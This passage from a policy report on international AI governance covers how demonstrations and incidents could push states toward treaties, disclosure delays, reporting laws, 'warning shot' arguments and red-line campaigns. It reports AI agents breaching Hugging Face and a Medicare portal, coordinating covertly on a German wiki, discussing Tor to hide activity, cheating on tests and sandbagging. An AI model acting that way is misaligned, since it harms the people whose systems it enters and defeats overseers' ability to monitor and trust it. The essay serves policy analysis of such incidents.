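The effect on the disagreement was much smaller. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to the evaluation question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent. This is largely because the sceptics thought a positive finding so unlikely. Anyone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent is also limited in how much they can expect to change it. If a piece of evidence would raise their estimate to 1 per cent, they cannot consistently think it more than 10 per cent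 likely to appear, because a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1.

But the groups might be able to agree about what to do without agreeing about the risk. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

In the last row of the table, the median member of each group expected to learn nothing from four peer-reviewed examples, which is discouraging for researchers who hope to persuade people with laboratory papers. One participant thought such behaviour was easy to produce, and another objected that everything depended on who judged what counted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but open to real-world demonstrations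 of dangerous abilities.

Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned group it was whether respected AI safety researchers would. The median sceptic's view would not have changed if those researchers had changed theirs.

These results come from 22 people predicting their own reactions, and the institute chose them as forecasters and experts, not as officials. The figures are also unstable. On the question about lethal events, the sceptics' answer was 1.3 per cent when participants spent an hour on it and 0.32 per cent when they spent ten minutes, while the concerned group's answer rose from 17 per cent to 37 per cent with the shorter time.

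### Claude Mythos Preview

Officials faced a real demonstration in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies access so they could fix their products.

In one of its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute had models carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The institute cautioned that its network had no active defenders, so the result did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company. Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, nevertheless called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger.

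In June the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's later models. The government feared a dangerous technology and used a demonstration of it to justify keeping it in the country, without asking other states to accept a common limit.

This was the easiest response available. Anthropic is an American company, so Washington could act without anyone else's consent. The tests had also shown what the model could do for its users. Officials who conclude that a tool is dangerous in the wrong hands will try to control who can use it, and they may want more of it for themselves. To negotiate a limit, Washington would have had to explain the evidence to China, which could have revealed unrepaired software flaws that any intelligence agency could use.

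In the two-state model, a demonstration of power can work against a treaty. Suppose it raises the prize for racing alone (A) from 10 to 14 but leaves each state's estimate of the risk of disaster (q) at 0.02. The extra value to each state of mutual restraint over a race between them (V) stays at 4, while the temptation to cheat (T) rises from 8 to 12. The patience that an agreement needs, T/(T + V), rises from 8/12 (0.67) to 12/16 (0.75), so the agreement becomes harder to keep. A demonstration helps only if it raises states' fear of the technology enough to outweigh their greater desire to own it.

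Restricting access also has drawbacks. A foreign bank may run the same flawed software as an American one but lack access to the best tool for finding the flaws. Governments that are shut out have more reason to fund their own models. Once they succeed, the restriction doesn't protect anyone from those models, which strengthens the case for an agreement.

Mythos Preview may still have helped diplomacy a little. The tests had made the danger of misuse vivid, and Trump and Xi agreed to their dialogue on AI the month after the model's announcement. But the easing of the trade dispute explains the timing at least as well.

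### Why a rival might not believe a demonstration

The easiest way to dismiss a demonstration is to object to its test conditions. British evaluators had relaxed some safeguards for their July tests, so Eurasia Review warns against reading the results as a failure rate for AI products on sale. It adds that investigators found no harm from any of the 19 unauthorised actions they identified. But a test with every safeguard in place might reveal nothing until the safeguards failed, so evaluators have to choose between a realistic test and an informative one, and sceptics can object to either.

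The developer's motives are another reason for doubt. A company that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising it, and may hope for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Officials in Beijing also worry that an American warning could be a trick to make China slow down.

Repetition weakens demonstrations too. Researchers have repeatedly shown that some models cheat at tasks or deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, and no international agreement has followed. Officials may also worry about different things than specialists do. A model that tried to copy itself to another computer would greatly worry a specialist, but a defence minister might see it as an oddity that the company had caught, and worry much more about a model that could disable a power station.

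Two episodes from nuclear history suggest what makes a demonstration credible to a rival. In July 1946, weeks after proposing international control of atomic energy, the United States invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones, to watch it test an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The observers could see that the bomb worked, but it was an American bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

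The second episode began with a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States delayed ratifying it, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The measurements settled a technical argument that neither side could have settled by publishing its own figures, though greatly improved relations also contributed to the outcome.

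The nearest equivalent for AI would be for American and Chinese institutes to agree on a test and each run it on its own country's models. Neither would have to hand over model weights. If both found agents escaping, each government would hear this from its own experts, whose opinions counted most in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. This would also be much closer to the shared shock in the two-state model than an American company's announcement is.

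The institutes would need comparable records. Eurasia Review proposes a short standard report on each failure or near miss, covering the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, how anyone detected and stopped it, and whom it affected. The report would separate what the agent did from theories about why it did so, and the agent's explanation would not replace logs. Methods of attack could stay in confidential reports, although each government would then have to trust that the other had left out only what was dangerous to share.

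A government could still hide a bad result or run the test carelessly. Observers from the other country would reduce that risk, but developers and security agencies would resist letting them in. Even if the result is honest, a sceptic who expects AI to be harmless can dismiss almost any finding as a technicality. The two countries could make this harder by writing down, before the test, which result would oblige them to begin negotiating a limit.

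## What happens when an incident is hidden or disclosed late?

An accident, like the result of an agreed test, can bring governments into negotiations only if someone reports it honestly. An incident that only a few engineers know about cannot alarm a minister. By the time Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, Anthropic's models had entered outside systems during tests. In the same month, OpenAI's agents began using a German website as a message board. The public knew about neither incident, so neither could add to the pressure for an agreement.

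### Why companies and governments stay quiet

A company that admits to an incident gives the victims evidence for a lawsuit. The admission may also put off investors, which matters to a company that plans to sell shares to the public. OpenAI plans to do so but has delayed the sale (see Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*).

People who hide an incident may also see no harm in doing so. A hacker once broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because the forum held no customer data. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*.

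OpenAI says it delayed telling Australia about the Medicare breach because it wanted to give a complete account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of the agents' behaviour (NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

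Governments also have secrets to protect, such as the intercepted signals behind the false report about the Chinese ship, and any admission gives a rival material for propaganda. Even a victim's government may want to control when an incident is disclosed. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, the head of information security at Services Australia said he would ask the company to publish nothing "without mutual agreement", according to documents that Information Age described.

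The country whose companies disclose the most can end up looking the most dangerous. Nearly all the known incidents of 2026 involve American developers. Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents, noticed fewer or published fewer, and outsiders cannot tell which. American officials may become less willing to support disclosure if it seems only to embarrass their own side.

### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

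The table below counts the days from each event to the first public report. Where only the month of an event is known, the table gives a range that covers the whole month. The Maritime Executive says the false report about the Chinese ship came at the height of the Iran conflict but gives no date, so the range for that event covers March to May. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's cases to April.

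| Incident | Date of event | First public report | Lag in days | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 | The victim; OpenAI admitted its part on day 10 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | 97 | Australia's government; OpenAI told it on day 84 |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April | 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest | The developer |
| Google's breaches | Unclear | By October | Unknown | The developer |
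| German website | From May | 4 September | 96–126 | Outside researchers, through Reuters |
| File uploaded by an OpenAI model | October 2025 | 16 September | 320–350 | The developer |
| Chinese ship | Spring | 18 September | 110–201 | Unnamed sources, through CNN |

Hugging Face was by far the quickest to disclose, although it did not yet know who had attacked it (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In every other case where the delay is known, disclosure took about three months or longer. There are only seven cases, and four involve OpenAI, so they do not show how quickly the industry as a whole reports incidents.

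One disclosure may encourage others. The International Bar Association noted that Anthropic and Meta revealed their agents' intrusions only after OpenAI had admitted its own. Companies may find it easier to disclose an incident once the problem looks common, or a competitor's incident may prompt them to search their own records.

An incident can be disclosed late partly because no one noticed it at first. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach of the Medicare portal by 12 August, 55 days after the company's agent entered it. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, and the prime minister told the public 13 days after that. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

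The uploaded file took even longer to be disclosed. An OpenAI model had put the file on a public website in order to cite it as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the upload to October 2025, and OpenAI appears to have discovered it on 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI didn't notice the upload for about seven months, then didn't disclose it for nearly four more. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay.

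The table also leaves out incidents that are still secret, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all incidents come to light after 60 days and half after 600. A list of 2026 incidents drawn up that December would contain only the first kind. Its average delay would be 60 days, while the true average would be 330. Some incidents may never come to light, because staff in military commands can go to prison for talking about errors and some companies keep too few records to notice their own failures.

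### Three attempts at concealment

On the morning of 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but the mix of radioactive particles pointed to a damaged reactor, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening but played down the damage and did not disclose its full extent until 25 August, according to The Option Space. Other governments could now complain about the failure to notify them promptly as well as the fallout, and the notification convention addressed that failure.

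The Soviet Union had hidden an earlier accident much more successfully. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city closed to foreigners, and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and Soviet doctors who visited America in 1988 persuaded many experts to accept the official explanation. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

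An early admission would have been strong evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Suspicion alone had a much weaker effect. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to tell one another about unusual outbreaks of disease, but only voluntarily.

China concealed SARS for months. The first known cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, and China reported the outbreak to the WHO the following February, after rumours had spread. That month an infected doctor carried the virus to a Hong Kong hotel, where other guests caught it and took it abroad. In April the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong told journalists that Beijing had far more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April officials raised the city's case count from 37 to 339, and the health minister lost his job.

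China had no treaty duty to report SARS because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2005 revision, begun before the outbreak, widened the duty and made concealment harder. The WHO may now use information from unofficial sources, such as doctors and journalists, and a government must reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks whether a report is true. Disputes over COVID-19 later showed that these duties do not guarantee openness.

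The concealment of Chernobyl in 1986 and SARS in 2003 became a grievance in itself, one that new rules could address, because fallout and sick travellers reached other countries. At Sverdlovsk, the wind carried the anthrax spores over Soviet territory, so foreign governments had no measurements of their own.

### What could play the part of the Swedish detectors?

The instruments at Forsmark did not depend on Soviet cooperation, and their readings helped to identify the source. For AI, the nearest equivalent is often a victim's computer logs. Hugging Face's logs revealed the July attack, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could identify the attacker from its own evidence. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that OpenAI had found during its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI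 accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised only then that its incident and Hugging Face's were the same.

Hugging Face also published a detailed report of the attack when OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). But victims do not always notice attacks. Services Australia's systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, and Cyprus Mail reported that the government's investigation would examine why.

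The closest parallel to Forsmark is probably the discovery of AI agents' edits to the German website, a wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits while searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity. They had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI confirmed its role the day after Reuters published the findings.

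This method worked partly because the agents were careless. They discussed using Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, and more capable agents might leave fewer clues. Evidence can also be visible for months before anyone understands it. The website's moderator had begun deleting the agents' pages in June, but the activity did not become public until September.

Outside evaluators understand such evidence better, but they often depend on the company for access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The activity on the German website had begun in May, so it fell outside their investigation.

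Evaluators can also raise false alarms. On 6 August the American start-up Frontier Security announced that a Chinese model, Kimi-K3, had escaped from a closed test environment and found the test answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Two days later the company admitted that its own settings had allowed the model to use GitHub (AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?*). During a crisis, one government could accuse another within those two days.

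Insiders have revealed things that no external instrument could. CNN's sources exposed the false report about the Chinese ship, and people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that it had known about the German website for weeks. Such insiders take a considerable risk. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating them. An employee thinking of speaking to a foreign government or a journalist would probably need stronger protection than a company policy.

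Intelligence services may notice a rival's incident but keep it secret. The CIA received reports of a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals and released them only in 1977, after a freedom of information request. An agency that disclosed a Chinese AI incident would have to persuade people who suspected it of propaganda, perhaps without revealing how it knew.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

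Governments would depend less on luck to learn about incidents if developers had to report them. Several laws now require this, but their deadlines usually start when a developer learns of an incident, not when it happens.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Unexpected behaviour that causes no serious harm or security breach |
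| California, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Most categories require injury, death or a catastrophic risk |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State officials | Similar to California's |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | 6 or 12 business days for simpler cases | The public | No fixed deadline for complex cases |

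EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets the deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports are not public. OpenAI has signed the code, but its agents' posts on the German website don't fit neatly into any of these categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

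These deadlines would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner if they had applied. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told Australia. But the breach injured nobody, so it would probably have fallen outside both American laws. Even if it had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to state officials, who would have had no duty to warn Australia.

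*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features that designers of such systems must decide on, including what happens after a report is made. That feature may be the most important for a treaty, because a report that stays in one government's files cannot influence another government.

OpenAI introduced its own disclosure framework on 16 September, after admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Cases that affect outsiders follow a slower track with no fixed deadline, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them (The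 Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)). The incidents that matter most to other countries therefore have no fixed deadline for disclosure.

### Would compulsory reporting make companies look less closely?

*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the German episode proved AI companies should not decide for themselves what to disclose. One objection to compulsory reporting is that a company has to report only what it knows, so it may choose to investigate less.

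An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a review of old records costs a company $1 million and finds 20 incidents, and fixing each one saves the company $200,000, so the review gains it $3 million. If the company must also report the incidents, and each report costs $300,000 in legal fees and bad publicity, the same review loses it $3 million. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, the kind of search a company in this position might never start.

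A law could require companies to keep records and search them, although inspectors would have to judge whether the search was thorough. It could also make reporting less risky. In 2001 Denmark began requiring air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, but promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment for most mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This is good evidence that people will report more of what they already know when it is safe, but weaker evidence that companies will look harder for problems. A confidential report also cannot alarm the public or a rival government, so officials would need to publish a version of it or share one abroad for it to affect diplomacy.

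Penalties for hiding incidents work only if outsiders are likely to discover the incidents. Suppose a company saves $20 million by hiding an incident, and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The fine would have to exceed $200 million for the company to lose money on average by hiding it. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If outsiders had a 50 per cent chance, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough. Public funding for researchers who search the internet for stray agents, or for hosting companies that compare their logs, could therefore provide some of the deterrence of a much larger fine. It would also give foreign governments evidence that did not come from the developer.

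## Is it reasonable to count on a disaster to bring states together?

Prompt disclosure would let governments learn from incidents while they are small. Some people who worry about AI doubt that small incidents will be enough to bring states together, and some have said they hope for a larger one. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety announced that Sherman, a journalist, would turn AI risk into "a kitchen-table conversation". Sherman, who has since left, has also said he hoped for a warning shot that year: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." *Warning shots: a theory*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, reports that many people have told its author the same thing, which the author calls "grim".

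There is a serious argument for hoping that a disaster will bring states together. Officials have little time, and warnings about a system that nobody has built yet compete with problems that voters already have. Disasters get officials' attention, as Chernobyl and the September 2001 attacks did. If a much worse AI disaster is coming, a smaller one that led governments to prevent it would save far more people than it killed.

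Suppose AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and a disaster with 10,000 deaths would frighten governments into rules that cut the chance to 4 per cent. On average, the rules would save 80 million lives, 8,000 times as many people as the disaster killed. But if the disaster set off an arms race that raised the chance to 6 per cent, the arms race would cause 80 million more deaths on average. On these invented numbers, whether the disaster would save lives overall depends almost entirely on how governments would react.

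Predicting a disaster is different from wanting one. Stuart Russell, who passed on the executive's remark about Chernobyl, told a conference in Singapore in May 2026 that people would respond to an AI disaster on that scale by saying "shut it down". He meant this as a reason to act earlier and advised, "Don't wait for Chernobyl", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*. Someone can also rely on a disaster without wanting one, by putting off work on a treaty until political conditions improve.

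### A suitable disaster may not come in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody would be left to learn from such a system's failure, so any disaster that people survived would have to come from a much weaker system. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so every incident before the fatal one might look minor.

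As a rough calculation, suppose that incidents serious enough to persuade governments happen at random, once every five years on average, and that AI becomes impossible to contain in three years. The chance of at least one such incident within those three years is 1 − e^(−3/5), or about 45 per cent. If governments then had a 41 per cent chance of completing a treaty, as in the example of the week-long blackout, the overall chance would be about 18 per cent. Allowing for the time that negotiations take would lower it further.

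Incidents involving weak systems can still give a useful warning if stronger systems share their faults. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because their training rewarded results, and developers train more capable models in the same way. But if AI's abilities jump, there may be little time between the first system that frightens officials and the first that nobody can stop. Experts disagree about how likely a jump is, so anyone relying on a disaster cannot be sure that states would have time to respond.

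### People may get used to the danger

A series of incidents may never alarm anyone if each seems only slightly worse than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that, around 2010, people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When researchers later reported such behaviour in laboratory tests, the response was roughly "a collective shrug". If the attempts become more competent gradually, each one will already seem familiar.

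The events of 2026 partly contradict this, because speakers at that autumn's UN General Assembly had clearly not stopped paying attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Many of those speakers were concerned about access to AI as well as its dangers.

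Governments may also be able to slow habituation. In experiments on climate change, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people perceived a greater impact when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a gradual rise in temperature. Governments could apply the same idea to AI by agreeing in advance to respond once a set threshold is crossed, such as an agent entering another government's network without permission. Officials would then have a specific, dated event to respond to rather than only a gradual trend.

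### Each side may see what it expected

Even a sudden disaster may not change minds. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that misuse was the real danger all along, and that they must move faster to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

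Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that the GTG-1002 hackers had used Claude and argued that the abilities they had misused also made the model crucial for defence. This may well be true, but it shows how a company can present an attack carried out with its product as a reason to use the product more. Scott Bessent likewise treated the attacks on French refrigerators as evidence against Chinese models, which he already regarded as a threat.

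Evidence can still persuade people who have said beforehand what would change their minds. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study named specific findings that would raise their estimates at least tenfold. But they were forecasters with no commercial or electoral interests at stake.

### The response may make things worse

Public anger after a disaster can also lead to the wrong remedy. Some supporters of nuclear power say this happened after Three Mile Island. Just Security reports that more than half of Americans favoured expanding nuclear energy in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. Countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal, and air pollution from coal kills many more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. An AI disaster could similarly lead governments to restrict useful medical software while military laboratories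 carried on as before.

Just Security's article agrees with the hopeful campaigners that a disaster could stop AI development, but treats this as a reason to prevent one. It warns that an incident could bring "overly burdensome regulation" and let China overtake the United States. The nuclear example is not clear-cut, though. Rising costs and slowing demand had already led American power companies to cancel reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

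A shock could also speed up the race. *Warning shots: risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans already had a general idea of Soviet progress, but Sputnik frightened them. Within a year Congress had passed a law that greatly increased spending on education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, had tripled.

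An AI accident would be less tempting to imitate than a rival's success like Sputnik. But if a model disabled a power grid by accident, armed forces would also see what such a model could do on purpose. A government might respond by restricting foreign access, as happened after Claude Mythos Preview, and it might also take closer control of the company that made the model.

### Hoping for harm

People killed in a disaster that led to better AI policy would not have agreed to die for that result. *Warning shots: a theory* imagines telling the public that experts had known people were at risk but had thought them too stupid to understand until some of them died.

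Someone defending the hope for a disaster could reply that hoping does not cause one. A person may hope that a relative who smokes has a mild heart attack and gives up cigarettes, without wishing them ill. This is a fair defence of a private thought, but the comparison is weak because the smoker benefits from the warning, whereas an AI disaster would kill some people and the lesson would benefit others.

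If campaigners say publicly that they are counting on a disaster, opponents can accuse them of wanting people to die, and may then dismiss their warnings as wishful thinking. An evaluator who reports a dangerous test result needs officials to believe he would have preferred a reassuring one. Counting on a disaster also gives companies an excuse to wait, because an executive who thinks only a disaster will bring regulation may see little point in supporting a modest law today.

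A warning might not need any victims. One reader of the essay argued that people change their beliefs when something feels vivid, even if it is fictional. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, although he had many other reasons to do so.

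### Could people prepare to use a warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out a useful warning shot, but they think society is not ready to learn from one. They compare AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. This understanding let them fix the problems, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

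This was written in August 2025. The investigators of the July 2026 attack did find out why many agents had joined in, but only from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete and does not explain how the model that produced it works.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main example of a wasted warning. Before the pandemic, experts had worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and afterwards many scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. They argue that even a small chance that such research had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, which few laboratories do. Instead, the question became a political fight, and most of the research continued. The United States moved to restrict its own funding in May 2025, but other governments did not join it in a common ban.

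They take a different lesson from the September 2001 attacks. Some American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to argue for doing so, although Iraq had not carried them out. Politicians with a plan ready might use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. The example is not very reassuring, because the plan that was ready in 2001 led to a long and deadly war.

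Other people in AI safety have proposed ways to detect and use a warning shot. They want better evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so that someone notices the event. They also want to have draft policies and allies in several governments before it happens. They believe that the first three days of news coverage largely decide whether the public sees the event as one company's mistake or as part of a wider problem, so they would brief officials and propose a specific policy in that time. They stress that nobody should try to cause a warning shot, and that a good strategy should work even if none comes.

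Three days can be too short to learn the facts, and in July it would not have been enough to learn that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Preparing a draft treaty is safer than preparing an explanation, because a duty to report incidents makes sense whatever caused the latest one. The voluntary nuclear guidelines that existed before Chernobyl were useful for the same reason.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

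Campaigners who did not want to wait for a disaster launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, one of the lead organisers, said the goal was to prevent irreversible harm, "not to react after a major incident occurs", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

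The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have now signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported at the launch that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed but their chief executives had not.

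A red line is a complete ban on a particular use or behaviour of AI. The organisers' examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and developing systems that can copy themselves without human permission or that people cannot immediately switch off after losing control. The campaign does not endorse any specific line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. This probably made the call easier to sign, but it postponed the hardest work, which is agreeing on the lines. The attack on Hugging Face might not have crossed any of the example lines, because OpenAI could stop its agents and the example on hacking concerns critical infrastructure.

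The organisers also proposed a series of steps, ending in something easier than a finished agreement.

| Proposed step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February | The organisers held a workshop there but reported no endorsement by states |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on red lines | The panel published an account of the Hugging Face attack in September |
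| The UN dialogue in Geneva in July leads to a document defining red lines | The dialogue met, but no agreed set of red lines has followed |
| By the end of 2026, the General Assembly invites negotiations, or ministers from willing states launch them | Neither has happened |

According to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*, the next session of the UN dialogue is in May 2027, well after the deadline.

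The closest that governments have come to a red line is the September statement on human control, which Finland and Norway initiated. Its signatories proposed an international body that could set rules, carry out inspections and bring states together when AI crossed "the limits of permitted capabilities", according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*. They did not say where the limits should be or open negotiations on a treaty. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign. France, Italy and Poland did not sign either, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which counts 22 signatories.

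UN officials have also supported the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reported that Volker Türk asked for agreed limits in September. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that António Guterres called on states at the November summit in Barbados to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks. He wants it within a year, which would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December. Autonomous weapons, one of the organisers' examples, were already the subject of separate talks. The Los Angeles Times reported that seven countries proposed starting negotiations on rules for them in November but failed to persuade the others.

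The agreement the signatories wanted will almost certainly not exist by the end of 2026. At the launch, Transformer had predicted trouble, mainly because of American opposition. In September the organisers joined another group, AI Safety Connect, in asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)). They also report that six workshops, with participants from several governments and AI companies, independently identified the same six areas of unacceptable risk. But workshop participants can agree on a list without committing their governments to act on it.

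Missing a deadline 15 months after the launch is only weak evidence that acting first cannot work, since even popular treaties often take longer.

### Treaties that came before a disaster

The organisers cite earlier treaties as proof that red lines are possible, but most of their examples followed great harm. Landmines had killed or injured many thousands of people before states banned them in 1997, and armies had used poison gas long before the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaties on Antarctica and outer space are better evidence that states can agree before such harm occurs.

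Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations at any time. It also sets aside disputes over territory. Those disputes had led Argentine forces to fire over the heads of a British party in 1952, but the countries acted to prevent a war in Antarctica before one had happened.

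The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where no country is known to have put one. The UN General Assembly had called on states not to put them there in October 1963, and the treaty made that call binding just over three years later. The Red Lines organisers had a similar path in mind when they proposed a General Assembly resolution. There had been earlier warnings, though. An American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites in 1962, and the Cuban Missile Crisis followed that autumn. The United States and the Soviet Union were still racing to the Moon when they signed, so the race that Sputnik started did not prevent a treaty on part of the same technology.

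The countries that signed these treaties gave up fairly little. Antarctica had little military value, and missiles on land or in submarines were more useful than bombs in orbit. Frontier AI already earns its developers billions of dollars, and the American and Chinese governments both expect it to matter in war. In the two-state model, this would make cheating much more tempting. The precedents are therefore more encouraging for a ban on something neither country wants to do, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, than for a limit on training. They are also a reason to act early, because an activity becomes harder to give up once companies and armies depend on it.

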